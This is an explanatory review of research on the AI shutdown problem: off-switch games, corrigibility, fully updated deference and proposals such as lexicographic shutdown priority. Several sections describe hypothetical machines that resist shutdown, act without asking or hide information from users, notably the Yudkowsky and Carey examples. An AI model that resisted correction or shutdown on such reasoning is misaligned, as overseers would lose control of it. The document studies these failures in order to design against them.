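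GOOD and REVOIR keep their hypotheses outside the network, in readable sentences. REVOIR also uses an explicit formula to calculate whether to ask a question, so a designer can trace a failure to ask to a missing hypothesis or a bad score. The language model still has to supply the hypotheses and the scores. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have it score each hypothesis in words, because the probabilities it assigns to text often change with typos and length.

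Researchers can also test whether a model's uncertainty affects its behaviour. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling three vision-language models to ask for clarification when they were unsure which object a description referred to. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty and ask suitable questions.

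*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a more mixed result from a task in which models place pieces with a human partner. The models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more uncertain. But when they went ahead and placed a piece, their uncertainty poorly predicted whether they were wrong. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct placement, the model was more uncertain about the wrong one only 55–66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Making the models hedge whenever their uncertainty was above its median would have caught 57–68% of the wrong placements, but they would also have hedged on 41–48% of the correct ones.

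## Why would uncertainty about the reward make a machine accept being switched off?

A person who reaches for a robot's off switch gives evidence about what they want, just as they do when they answer a question. A robot with a fixed objective has no use for that evidence. If its objective is to fetch coffee, it will fail once someone turns it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a robot unsure of the person's objective can have a reason to leave the switch alone.

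### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling the switch or bypassing the human in any other way. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

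| Robot's choice | Reward if the human would allow the action | Reward if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is what it expects from deferring minus what it expects from the better of the other two choices:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

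where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Deferring then avoids every loss the robot would risk by acting at once, and keeps every gain it would give up by switching itself off. The incentive is the smaller of these two advantages:

Δ = min(P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0])

A rational human will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so the robot never does worse by deferring to them. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, deferring is strictly the best choice.

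In an example from *Human Compatible*, a personal assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her ranges from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average.

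*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds a version in which Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, and it would be zero if Rob were certain that Alice would like the hotel.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a well-known result about the value of information. Someone who maximises expected reward can never expect to do worse by getting free information before a decision, because they can always ignore it. Rob only needs to know whether the booking is worth more or less than nothing, and Rob learns this from Alice's answer.

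The argument works only if the human's decision depends on U. Suppose lightning might turn the robot off, and the robot survives with probability p. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting at once and switching off. A robot that treats the human as another random hazard therefore has no positive incentive to leave the switch alone.

### When the human makes mistakes

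Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't show the child a big red off switch, because it has a good idea of what it is supposed to do and a toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an action is worth either 1 or −1 and switching off is worth 0. The robot thinks the action is worth 1 with probability p, and the human correctly decides whether to allow it with probability q. Acting at once has an expected value of 2p − 1. Deferring to the human has an expected value of pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q − 1. Deferring beats acting if q is greater than p, and it beats switching off if q is greater than 1 − p. So the robot defers when the human is more likely to be right than the robot's own best guess.

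A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 makes the right decision 73% of the time when the action is worth 1 or −1. A robot that is 80% sure the action is good will therefore go ahead without asking. If β is 5, the human is right 99.3% of the time, and the same robot asks. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide by β in the Boltzmann formula instead of multiplying by it, so in their paper β = 0 describes a perfectly rational human and a very large β describes a random one.)

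They also prove a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope of π measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as the action gets better. The last term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, close to the first hotel example, a rational human gives the robot an incentive to defer of 11.3 − 3.7 = 7.6. A human who decides by tossing a coin gives it an incentive of 0 − 5 = −5, so the robot acts at once.

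Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do without the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula. They reduce the robot's choice to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. The robot prefers deferring to acting if

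P(bad) × P(human right | bad) × (average loss) > P(good) × P(human wrong | good) × (average gain)

The left side is the loss the human prevents, and the right side is the gain the human gives up. The rule works for any beliefs about U, but it assumes that the human is as likely to misjudge a very good action as a slightly good one. A Boltzmann-rational human makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake, so the rule overestimates the harm from their mistakes.

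Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to defer but can make it less useful. A robot that ignores good evidence about Alice's tastes won't know which hotel to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy hint about the human's preferences. It earned the most reward when its uncertainty matched what the hint justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but lowered the reward, and the reward fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

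### Should a robot follow every order?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction, in which a human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot learns what the human wants from all the orders so far. The paper proves that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot can sometimes do better by disobeying, because it can use the earlier orders to recognise a mistake.

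Suppose a robot's owner has ordered coffee on ten mornings and orders tea on the eleventh. With the two hypotheses about coffee and tea used earlier and β = 1, the odds that the owner prefers coffee are about 8,100 to 1, so the robot brings coffee. That is the better choice if the owner misspoke, but not if the owner has a cold and wants tea. A robot whose model leaves out illness can't tell these cases apart.

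Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. When the robot's model left out some of the features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that followed every order. They therefore advise designers to prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

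They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it works out the reward function that best explains that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order using that function. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always pass this check. If the robot often fails, something is probably missing from its model, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped the robots with missing features and didn't make the others perform worse.

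They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. That seems sensible, though it means the designer has to override the robot's calculation precisely when the robot is confident.

### Does a robot always value an answer?

The result about free information applies to agents that maximise expected reward and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that designers might reasonably build robots that don't meet these conditions.

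For instance, a designer might want a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. One such rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of the probability of doing at least that well (here, its square). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is 80% sure an action is worth 1 rather than −1, and that the human judges correctly 70% of the time. Under this rule, acting at once is worth −1 + 0.8² × 2 = 0.28.

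If the robot asks and the human says no, the probability that the action is good falls to 63%. The same rule then gives acting a negative value, so the robot would switch itself off. Asking therefore yields −1 with probability 6%, 0 with probability 38% and 1 with probability 56%, which the rule values at −1 + 0.94² + 0.56² = 0.20. The robot prefers not to ask, because a wrong "no" could make it give up a good action. A robot that maximises expected reward would act whatever the human said, so hearing the answer would not harm it.

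Neth mentions that information can also be unwelcome under rules for agents that can't assign precise probabilities. Another problem is that a real robot will at best approximate Bayes' rule. If it gives any probability to updating wrongly, it will sometimes have reason to refuse free information, since it might misuse what it learns.

How much these points matter depends on the human. If Alice always judges correctly and her decision takes effect automatically, deferring gives Rob the better of U and 0 whatever U turns out to be, so even a very cautious rule should favour deferring. Cautious rules become a problem when her answers can mislead Rob, and problems with updating arise when he makes the final decision after hearing her.

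### Misleading answers

Answers can mislead for ordinary reasons. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may say she wants the expensive hotel because she thinks she ought to. Neth supposes that her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. If Rob puts the value between −10 and 90, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob does better without asking if ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The rule from Wängberg and colleagues gives the same threshold. The table also shows the original hotel example and a case where Rob is even more confident.

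| Range of values Rob considers possible | Book at once | Ask, if answers are always right | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

In the bottom row, Rob asks Alice only when she makes no more than about one mistake in 10,000. A robot that is confident enough will act without asking people, however reliable they are.

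Rob meets all the conditions for valuing free information in this example, yet it doesn't defer. Neth explains that deferring also gives up a choice. If Rob defers and Alice says no, it can't book the hotel, as it still could if it had only listened. With ε at 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, while listening is worth 40 because Rob then books whatever Alice says. After a "no", there is only a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, but she would gain 45 on average if she did and lose only 5 on average if she didn't. Booking therefore has an expected value of about 2.8, so Rob books despite her objection.

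One reply is that Rob is right not to defer. If it has good reason to think that Alice will love the hotel and that she sometimes misspeaks, booking serves her better on average, just as the car serves the toddler better by driving on. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the approach was attractive because designers can't write down the correct reward function. If deference depends on the prior, they still have much the same problem, because a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down.

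Neth also uses a higher-stakes example from Russell, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident in the plan and not quite sure it would understand people's answer, it may go ahead without asking.

The prior can also make the robot more willing to defer. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 99% and −500 with probability 1% (again, invented numbers). Acting at once is worth 4.9, and deferring to a person with error rate ε is worth 9.9 − 14.9ε, so the robot asks unless the error rate is above about 34%. Even though it is 99% sure the plan is good, it defers to people who are wrong a third of the time, because the possible loss is so large. Designers who want deference on irreversible decisions therefore need a prior that includes the possible disasters. This is easier than getting every probability right, but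 they still have to think of those disasters in advance.

### When the human and the machine know different things

So far the human has known what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider a human and an assistant who each see only part of the situation. In one example, the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether its code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

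| Human's system | Reward for running legacy code | Reward for running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. She refuses on version 1.0, because agreeing would give an average reward of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, because agreeing gives an average of 2. The average reward over all four cases is therefore 1.

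They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best they can do. So the assistant sometimes avoids giving the human the chance to stop it, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its reward, and in one case in four it runs code that she would have been right to block.

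Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without losing anything. An assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer. But making the human better informed can also lead the assistant to defer less, as the next example shows. It has three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code.

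| Human's system | Reward for running code A | Reward for running code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to defer to her every time and for her to approve the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and defer only for code B. She then knows that any request is for code B, and she refuses it on version 1.0, where it would do the most damage. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but she has no say over code A.

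Letting the assistant tell the human more can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues show that this happens in some games where communication is limited and the assistant gets one extra message. It can use that message to pick out the cases where the human's knowledge matters most, and act alone in the others, because deferring in those too would make the message less informative. If the assistant can describe everything it has seen, though, it can always defer at no loss.

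These plans bring the highest possible reward, but Garber and colleagues argue that there is still reason to object to them, because the reward in the model may leave out some of what the human cares about, such as being asked before anyone deletes her files. The main results also hold for a human who ignores what the assistant's requests might imply, so the examples don't depend on her being clever enough to interpret them. It is not known whether such cases are common in practice.

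### An assistant that hides things

A human can use an off switch well only if she can see what is going on. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) find three reasons why an assistant that fully shares her goals might still limit what she sees.

The assistant may hide information because it has no other way to tell her what it knows. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions so that any version she picks will work. If it could send her a message, it would not need to hide anything.

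The assistant may also alter what she sees to learn what she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. If both machines have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. The assistant can learn more by making one of them look like a graphics machine, and it can use what it learns when it later schedules jobs for her. It no longer has this reason if she can state her preferences directly.

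The third reason is human error. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She can learn which is better and by how much from a full manual. If she reads a short summary instead, she learns only which is better, so she treats it as worth 4, its average value. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, her expected reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she is more careless when the difference is small, and this outweighs the extra care she takes when it is large.

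Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. Someone who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. But few real users would know the policy, and someone who believed she was choosing a graphics machine would probably feel deceived.

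If the assistant has no private information and the human responds optimally, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere with what the human can see. In one example, the assistant turns error logging back on before installing some software, so that the human can see whether the installation worked. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which can reward a system for hiding error messages from the people who rate it.

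### Learning before deciding whether to defer

In the original off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Benavoli and colleagues add such a source by turning the game into a *signalling game*, in which someone with private knowledge sends a message to someone who has to act. The human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as the risotto comparisons described earlier. The robot uses them to estimate the human's utility function, then decides whether to adopt a new recipe, keep the old one or defer.

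The main result still holds. A robot that is still uncertain after reading the message always does best by deferring to a rational human. If the human makes random errors, the robot defers only if its uncertainty is large enough compared with those errors.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider the case where communication reduces the reward. Asking the human to decide takes one more message, so a robot that is certain of the human's utility function won't defer even to a perfectly rational human. They conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise a robot for sending messages.

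In 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. It never deferred to the human when it kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as a standard neural network would, but it sometimes deferred when it kept even a rough approximation of the posterior. The choice of approximation made fairly little difference. A robot with a single estimate treats its own decision as certainly right, so by its calculation a fallible human can only add occasional mistakes.

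This seems to contradict Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot with a single best estimate was especially obedient to its first order. But their robot hears the order before it chooses, and the estimate that best explains one order will usually recommend following it. Benavoli and colleagues' robot must decide, before it knows what the human will say, whether to let her choose. Their model also treats any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, so booking a hotel without asking counts the same as cutting the switch's wire. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates failing to defer from disabling the switch, with a model in which the human can send an explicit shutdown instruction and the robot can choose to block it.

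## Does the machine still defer once it has learned what it can?

The hotel examples showed that a robot that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. But Rob had only one booking to make. A machine that works for someone for years can foresee that it will know more later, and this may affect what it does now.

Whether this is a problem depends on what we want from deference. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have incentives to resist by default. A robot that is uncertain about a person's objective cooperates with interventions that it expects to serve that person. The two standards differ when the creators want to correct a machine that expects the correction to make things worse.

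### Learning the target instead of deferring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote that paper, describes the difficulty in *Problem of fully updated deference*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many on AI alignment. Suppose designers give a machine several candidate reward functions and lead it to believe that people know which one is right. They hope it will let them shut it down because they know something about its target that it doesn't. But the machine can instead find out what they know and then pursue the target itself. Once it has learned all it can, and so is *fully updated*, it has no further reason to defer.

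In Yudkowsky's example, the machine starts with three candidate functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each with a probability of one third. It comes to favour U₁ and acts on it, then sees its programmers approaching the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are equally likely. The page compares the machine's options algebraically, and the table uses invented numbers. If people know the right function, they can achieve 60 without the machine.

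| What the machine does | Worth if U₂ is right | Worth if U₃ is right | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pursues U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursues U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Finds the best compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shuts down and leaves the rest to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which is right, then pursues it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Without the last row, the machine would shut down, even though it is better than people at pursuing any particular target, because its best compromise would be worth 55 and what people could do would be worth 60. This result requires the candidates to conflict. Yudkowsky points out that if the only possibilities were paperclips and staples, filling the universe with half of each would probably do better on average than anything people would do. A wider range of candidates makes a good compromise harder to find, which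 makes people's knowledge more valuable.

With the last row, which subtracts 5 for the time spent learning, the machine compares what it could do with what people could do once both know the target, and 95 is more than 60. The machine doesn't need to be sure of learning the right function. If it has a probability q of identifying it, the last row is worth 100q − 5, which is more than 60 whenever q is above 0.65. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

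Making the machine believe that it can't learn which reward function is right wouldn't guarantee that it keeps deferring. The machine defers to people only because it expects their behaviour to depend on the right function, and if their behaviour does, the machine can learn about the function by watching them. If no evidence could settle which function is right, the machine would maximise the average of the remaining candidates, as any robot does when it can learn nothing more, so it can stop deferring without being certain.

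### When resistance does harm

The off-switch theorem seems to rule this out, because a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human. If the people in the table's example were rational and fully informed, they would let the machine keep learning, because that leads to an outcome worth 95. So the option in the last row is best only if the machine expects people to switch it off by mistake.

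Sometimes they would be making a mistake. If U₂ is the true reward function and the machine learns this, people end up with 95 instead of 60 because the machine resisted.

Now suppose the true reward function is U₄, which the designers left out. Under U₄, the outcomes the machine is aiming for are worth −1,000, so people are reaching for the switch. The machine still expects 95, because its table has no column for U₄, and it treats people's alarm as evidence about U₂ and U₃ or as a mistake. Including U₄ isn't enough if nothing people do could distinguish it from U₂, which can easily happen when the machine doesn't know how people turn their values into behaviour.

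In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander describes a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Horrified, people try to shut it down, explaining that if it stops, they will make a good world that will probably contain plenty of their favourite colour. The machine asks which colour that is, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about the colour and learned the right answer, but all of its hypotheses included the mistaken assumption that people wanted the universe filled with paperclips.

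According to Yudkowsky, people would also find it hard to correct the prior. A machine can predict what its current prior will lead it to conclude once it has all the evidence. It then has the same reason to resist a new prior as a machine with a fixed objective has to resist a new objective.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show how an error in the reward function affects deference. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The human recommends an action, but the robot chooses. The robot has the correct formula unless a programmer has made a sign error, which happens with probability 0.1. In that case, the robot uses 2 + 52θ and does not allow for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

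| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | Takes the risky action, worth 2 (45% of games) | Takes the safe action, worth 1 (45%) |
| Sign error | Takes the risky action, worth 2 (5%) | Takes the risky action, worth −50 (5%) |

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no recommendation can change its choice. The 5% of games in the bottom right corner contribute −2.5 to the average and the others contribute only 1.45, so the human loses 1.05 on average even when always giving the right advice.

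Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has taken its first step towards the risky outcome. But the faulty robot ignores the order for the same reason it ignored the advice. The theorems about deference don't apply here, since they assume the robot has the correct posterior.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can get a positive expected reward by always recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But this works only if the robot passes through a state where the human can give the order. In the next game, the faulty robot can bypass that state and does, so the human again has no strategy with a positive expected reward.

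Designers could offer the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then even a robot with the correct formula would shut down, which would benefit nobody. Carey also considers *utility indifference*, an idea from a 2010 report by Armstrong, in which the robot gets the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. In a simple version, this works if avoiding the shutdown state carries even a tiny penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts. If the designers adjust the reward to remove that difference too, the robot is exactly indifferent, and the theory no longer determines what it will do.

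Designers might catch a sign error this crude in testing. Carey argues that wrong priors and discount rates can cause the same trouble, and that some errors would pass the test that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which the robot checks its model against the human's first orders. Suppose a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always carries out the bad one. It predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but then keeps taking the bad action, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

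Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance game framework.

### What the two sides concede

Defenders of assistance games reply that fully updated deference isn't really an objection to uncertainty. They argue that the machine resists shutdown because it believes shutdown would be bad for people, so its resistance does no harm if that belief is true. A false belief would come from a fault in the prior or the code, and such faults would undermine almost any design. However, this reply requires the prior to give some probability to the true reward function, and a practical machine may be unable to reason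 with a prior that broad.

An off switch is also of little use if uncertainty produces deference only when the prior is good, because designers want the switch in case they get the prior wrong. They would still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Someone can accept this and still think uncertainty is worthwhile while machines have a lot left to learn. In the discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one commenter finds the problem of fully updated deference unconvincing but agrees that uncertainty about the reward matters only while there is still information to gain.

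Alexander also published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objects that a machine could be sure people want paperclips only if its prior ruled out everything else. Even if the prior excludes the true reward function, he argues, it may include one so similar that maximising it gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. Russell also defends learning preferences instead of writing them down, by analogy with finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do that in their head, but people can write an algorithm for it and prove that it is correct.

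Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that a perfect rule would produce a machine nobody needed to switch off. But he expects that a machine using any rule people can currently write down would settle on an average far from human values, even after it had taken in all the worthwhile evidence. Alexander thinks the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

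Alexander suggests that the argument also applies to a reward function that is only 0.1% wrong. Whether it does depends on what the 0.1% measures. Russell's figure is a limit on how much people lose, which rules out a disaster. But suppose a person cares about 1,000 things and the machine's reward function leaves out one of them, clean air. If each of the others can add at most 1 point, while filthy air can subtract 10,000, a machine that pollutes for a small gain elsewhere could do more harm than the other 999 things together could offset.

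### Priors that leave room for the truth

In theory, designers could avoid excluding the true reward function by using a prior that gives some probability to every reward function a computer program can express. But no machine could calculate with this prior exactly, and an approximation might leave out the true reward function.

A broad prior also doesn't help the machine choose between reward functions that fit all the evidence equally well. Suppose the machine gives a false reward function a probability of 90% and the true one 10%. If a plan is worth 10 under the false one and −50 under the true one, its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4, and the machine goes ahead. Protests don't change these probabilities, because they are equally likely under both reward functions. If the plan is worth −100 under the true one, its expected value is −1, and the machine never carries it out. The broad prior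 makes the machine more cautious, but doesn't make it respond more to what people say or do.

Perhaps the machine could add hypotheses when its old ones do badly. A commenter on the post *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that a good Bayesian reasoner never stops being correctable. If people give it about 30 bits of evidence that it should shut down, it should suspect that it is missing a hypothesis, because the alternative is a one-in-a-billion coincidence. The post's author replies that this kind of correction runs out after enough updates.

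Whether the machine still defers depends largely on how easily it can dismiss people's protests as a mistake. Suppose it starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its hypotheses leave out something important and a 1 in 100 chance that its owners have misunderstood its plan (the numbers are invented). Either would explain a frantic attempt to switch it off equally well, and nothing else would. After the attempt, the machine puts the probability that its hypotheses leave out something important at 1/11, or about 9%. Further attempts don't raise this figure, because the same misunderstanding explains them all. The owners would do better to show that they understand the plan and still object.

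Yudkowsky considers a more radical repair, a machine that believes its own reasoning about its target will come out wrong however much evidence it takes into account. Ordinary decision-makers, by contrast, update on new evidence and then trust the result. The basin post argues that it is easy to construct a toy prior in which one abstract belief never changes, but very hard to build this into a general reasoner that has to become confident about other things.

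### Giving shutdown its own priority

Designers could instead make deference a goal in its own right, so that it doesn't depend on what the machine still has to learn. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent:

- it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- it doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
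- it tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break;
- it preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley studied a narrower version of the problem, in which an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes three theorems by Thornley on how hard it is to meet all these requirements at once. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it, in some cases even if doing so leaves the agent worse off in other ways. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

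The more patient an agent is, the stronger its incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 1 at every future step unless someone shuts it down. Those rewards are worth 1 in total today with a discount factor of 0.5, and 99 with a discount factor of 0.99. The patient agent would therefore give up as much as 99 now to prevent shutdown. Making the agent impatient would weaken this incentive, but an impatient agent wouldn't be much use for long projects.

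Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A robot could receive a bonus for obeying an instruction, whether to stop or to carry on. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each unfinished task is worth 30. The robot will obey an instruction to stop if it has three tasks left, worth 90, but not if it has four, worth 120. An infinite bonus would fix this, but the robot could no longer choose between tasks, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 3.

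They therefore rank options *lexicographically*, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the second. The robot first checks which options obey the instruction and uses the value of the tasks only to choose among those, so no number of tasks can outweigh an order to stop. Full updating doesn't weaken this, since the ranking doesn't depend on uncertainty about the tasks. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the ranking in, because a robot could easily learn it wrongly. If the training data don't record which instruction was in force, the robot learns only whether people more often want it on or off.

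The incomplete preferences in Benavoli and colleagues' title address a different problem. Someone may be unable to rank a flat near their work against one near their parents. If forced to choose, they may answer differently each time. A robot that assumes they have one fixed ranking will treat this inconsistency as error and be less likely to defer. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" removes the apparent errors, but not the real ones. They prove that even with incomplete preferences, a robot with no uncertainty left has a better option than deferring to a fallible person. In that case, only the separate priority for shutdown protects the off switch.

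That priority applies to an instruction the robot has already received. A robot that can act earlier may still have a reason to keep the instruction from arriving, like Carey's robot that went around the shutdown state. Benavoli and colleagues don't model time or settle how to implement the ranking. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Nayebi, adds a separate goal of preserving access to the switch. Deference, switch access, truthfulness and low impact are all separate from the bounded task reward, and large gaps between the weights keep the goals in a strict order. Nayebi proves that an agent with these goals is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, and extends the guarantees to longer interactions. The proof assumes the agent has these goals, so designers would still have to make sure that a trained system does.

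Strict rankings can also cause problems when consequences are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot whose top priority is never to kill anyone might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive could end in a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier to handle, since the order is clear and people can prepare for the consequences. For instance, a pilot can take over if an aircraft's autopilot shuts down.

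*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) goes further and proposes AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system has no reason to resist shutdown, but it might manipulate people into shutting it down. Soares and colleagues had raised this danger, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome it.

Thornley's own proposal uses incomplete preferences differently. The agent has preferences only between futures of the same length, so it doesn't prefer a longer life to a shorter one. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in small grid worlds, where agents collected coins and could press a button that postponed their shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained the agents to choose short and long games equally often and to collect as many coins as possible in either, and the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

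Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and nine in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects nine. An agent that chooses the length at random collects five on average. It still counts as perfectly useful by the researchers' measure, which compares its result only with the best possible result for each length. The loss grows with the number of coins in the long game.

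### How often would a machine refuse?

Thorstad also doubts that a dangerous machine would be as hard to shut down as these arguments suggest. Thorstad's dog wants to eat the disgusting things he picks up on walks, but he drops them when asked. Thornley's main theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything. But a request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to comply.

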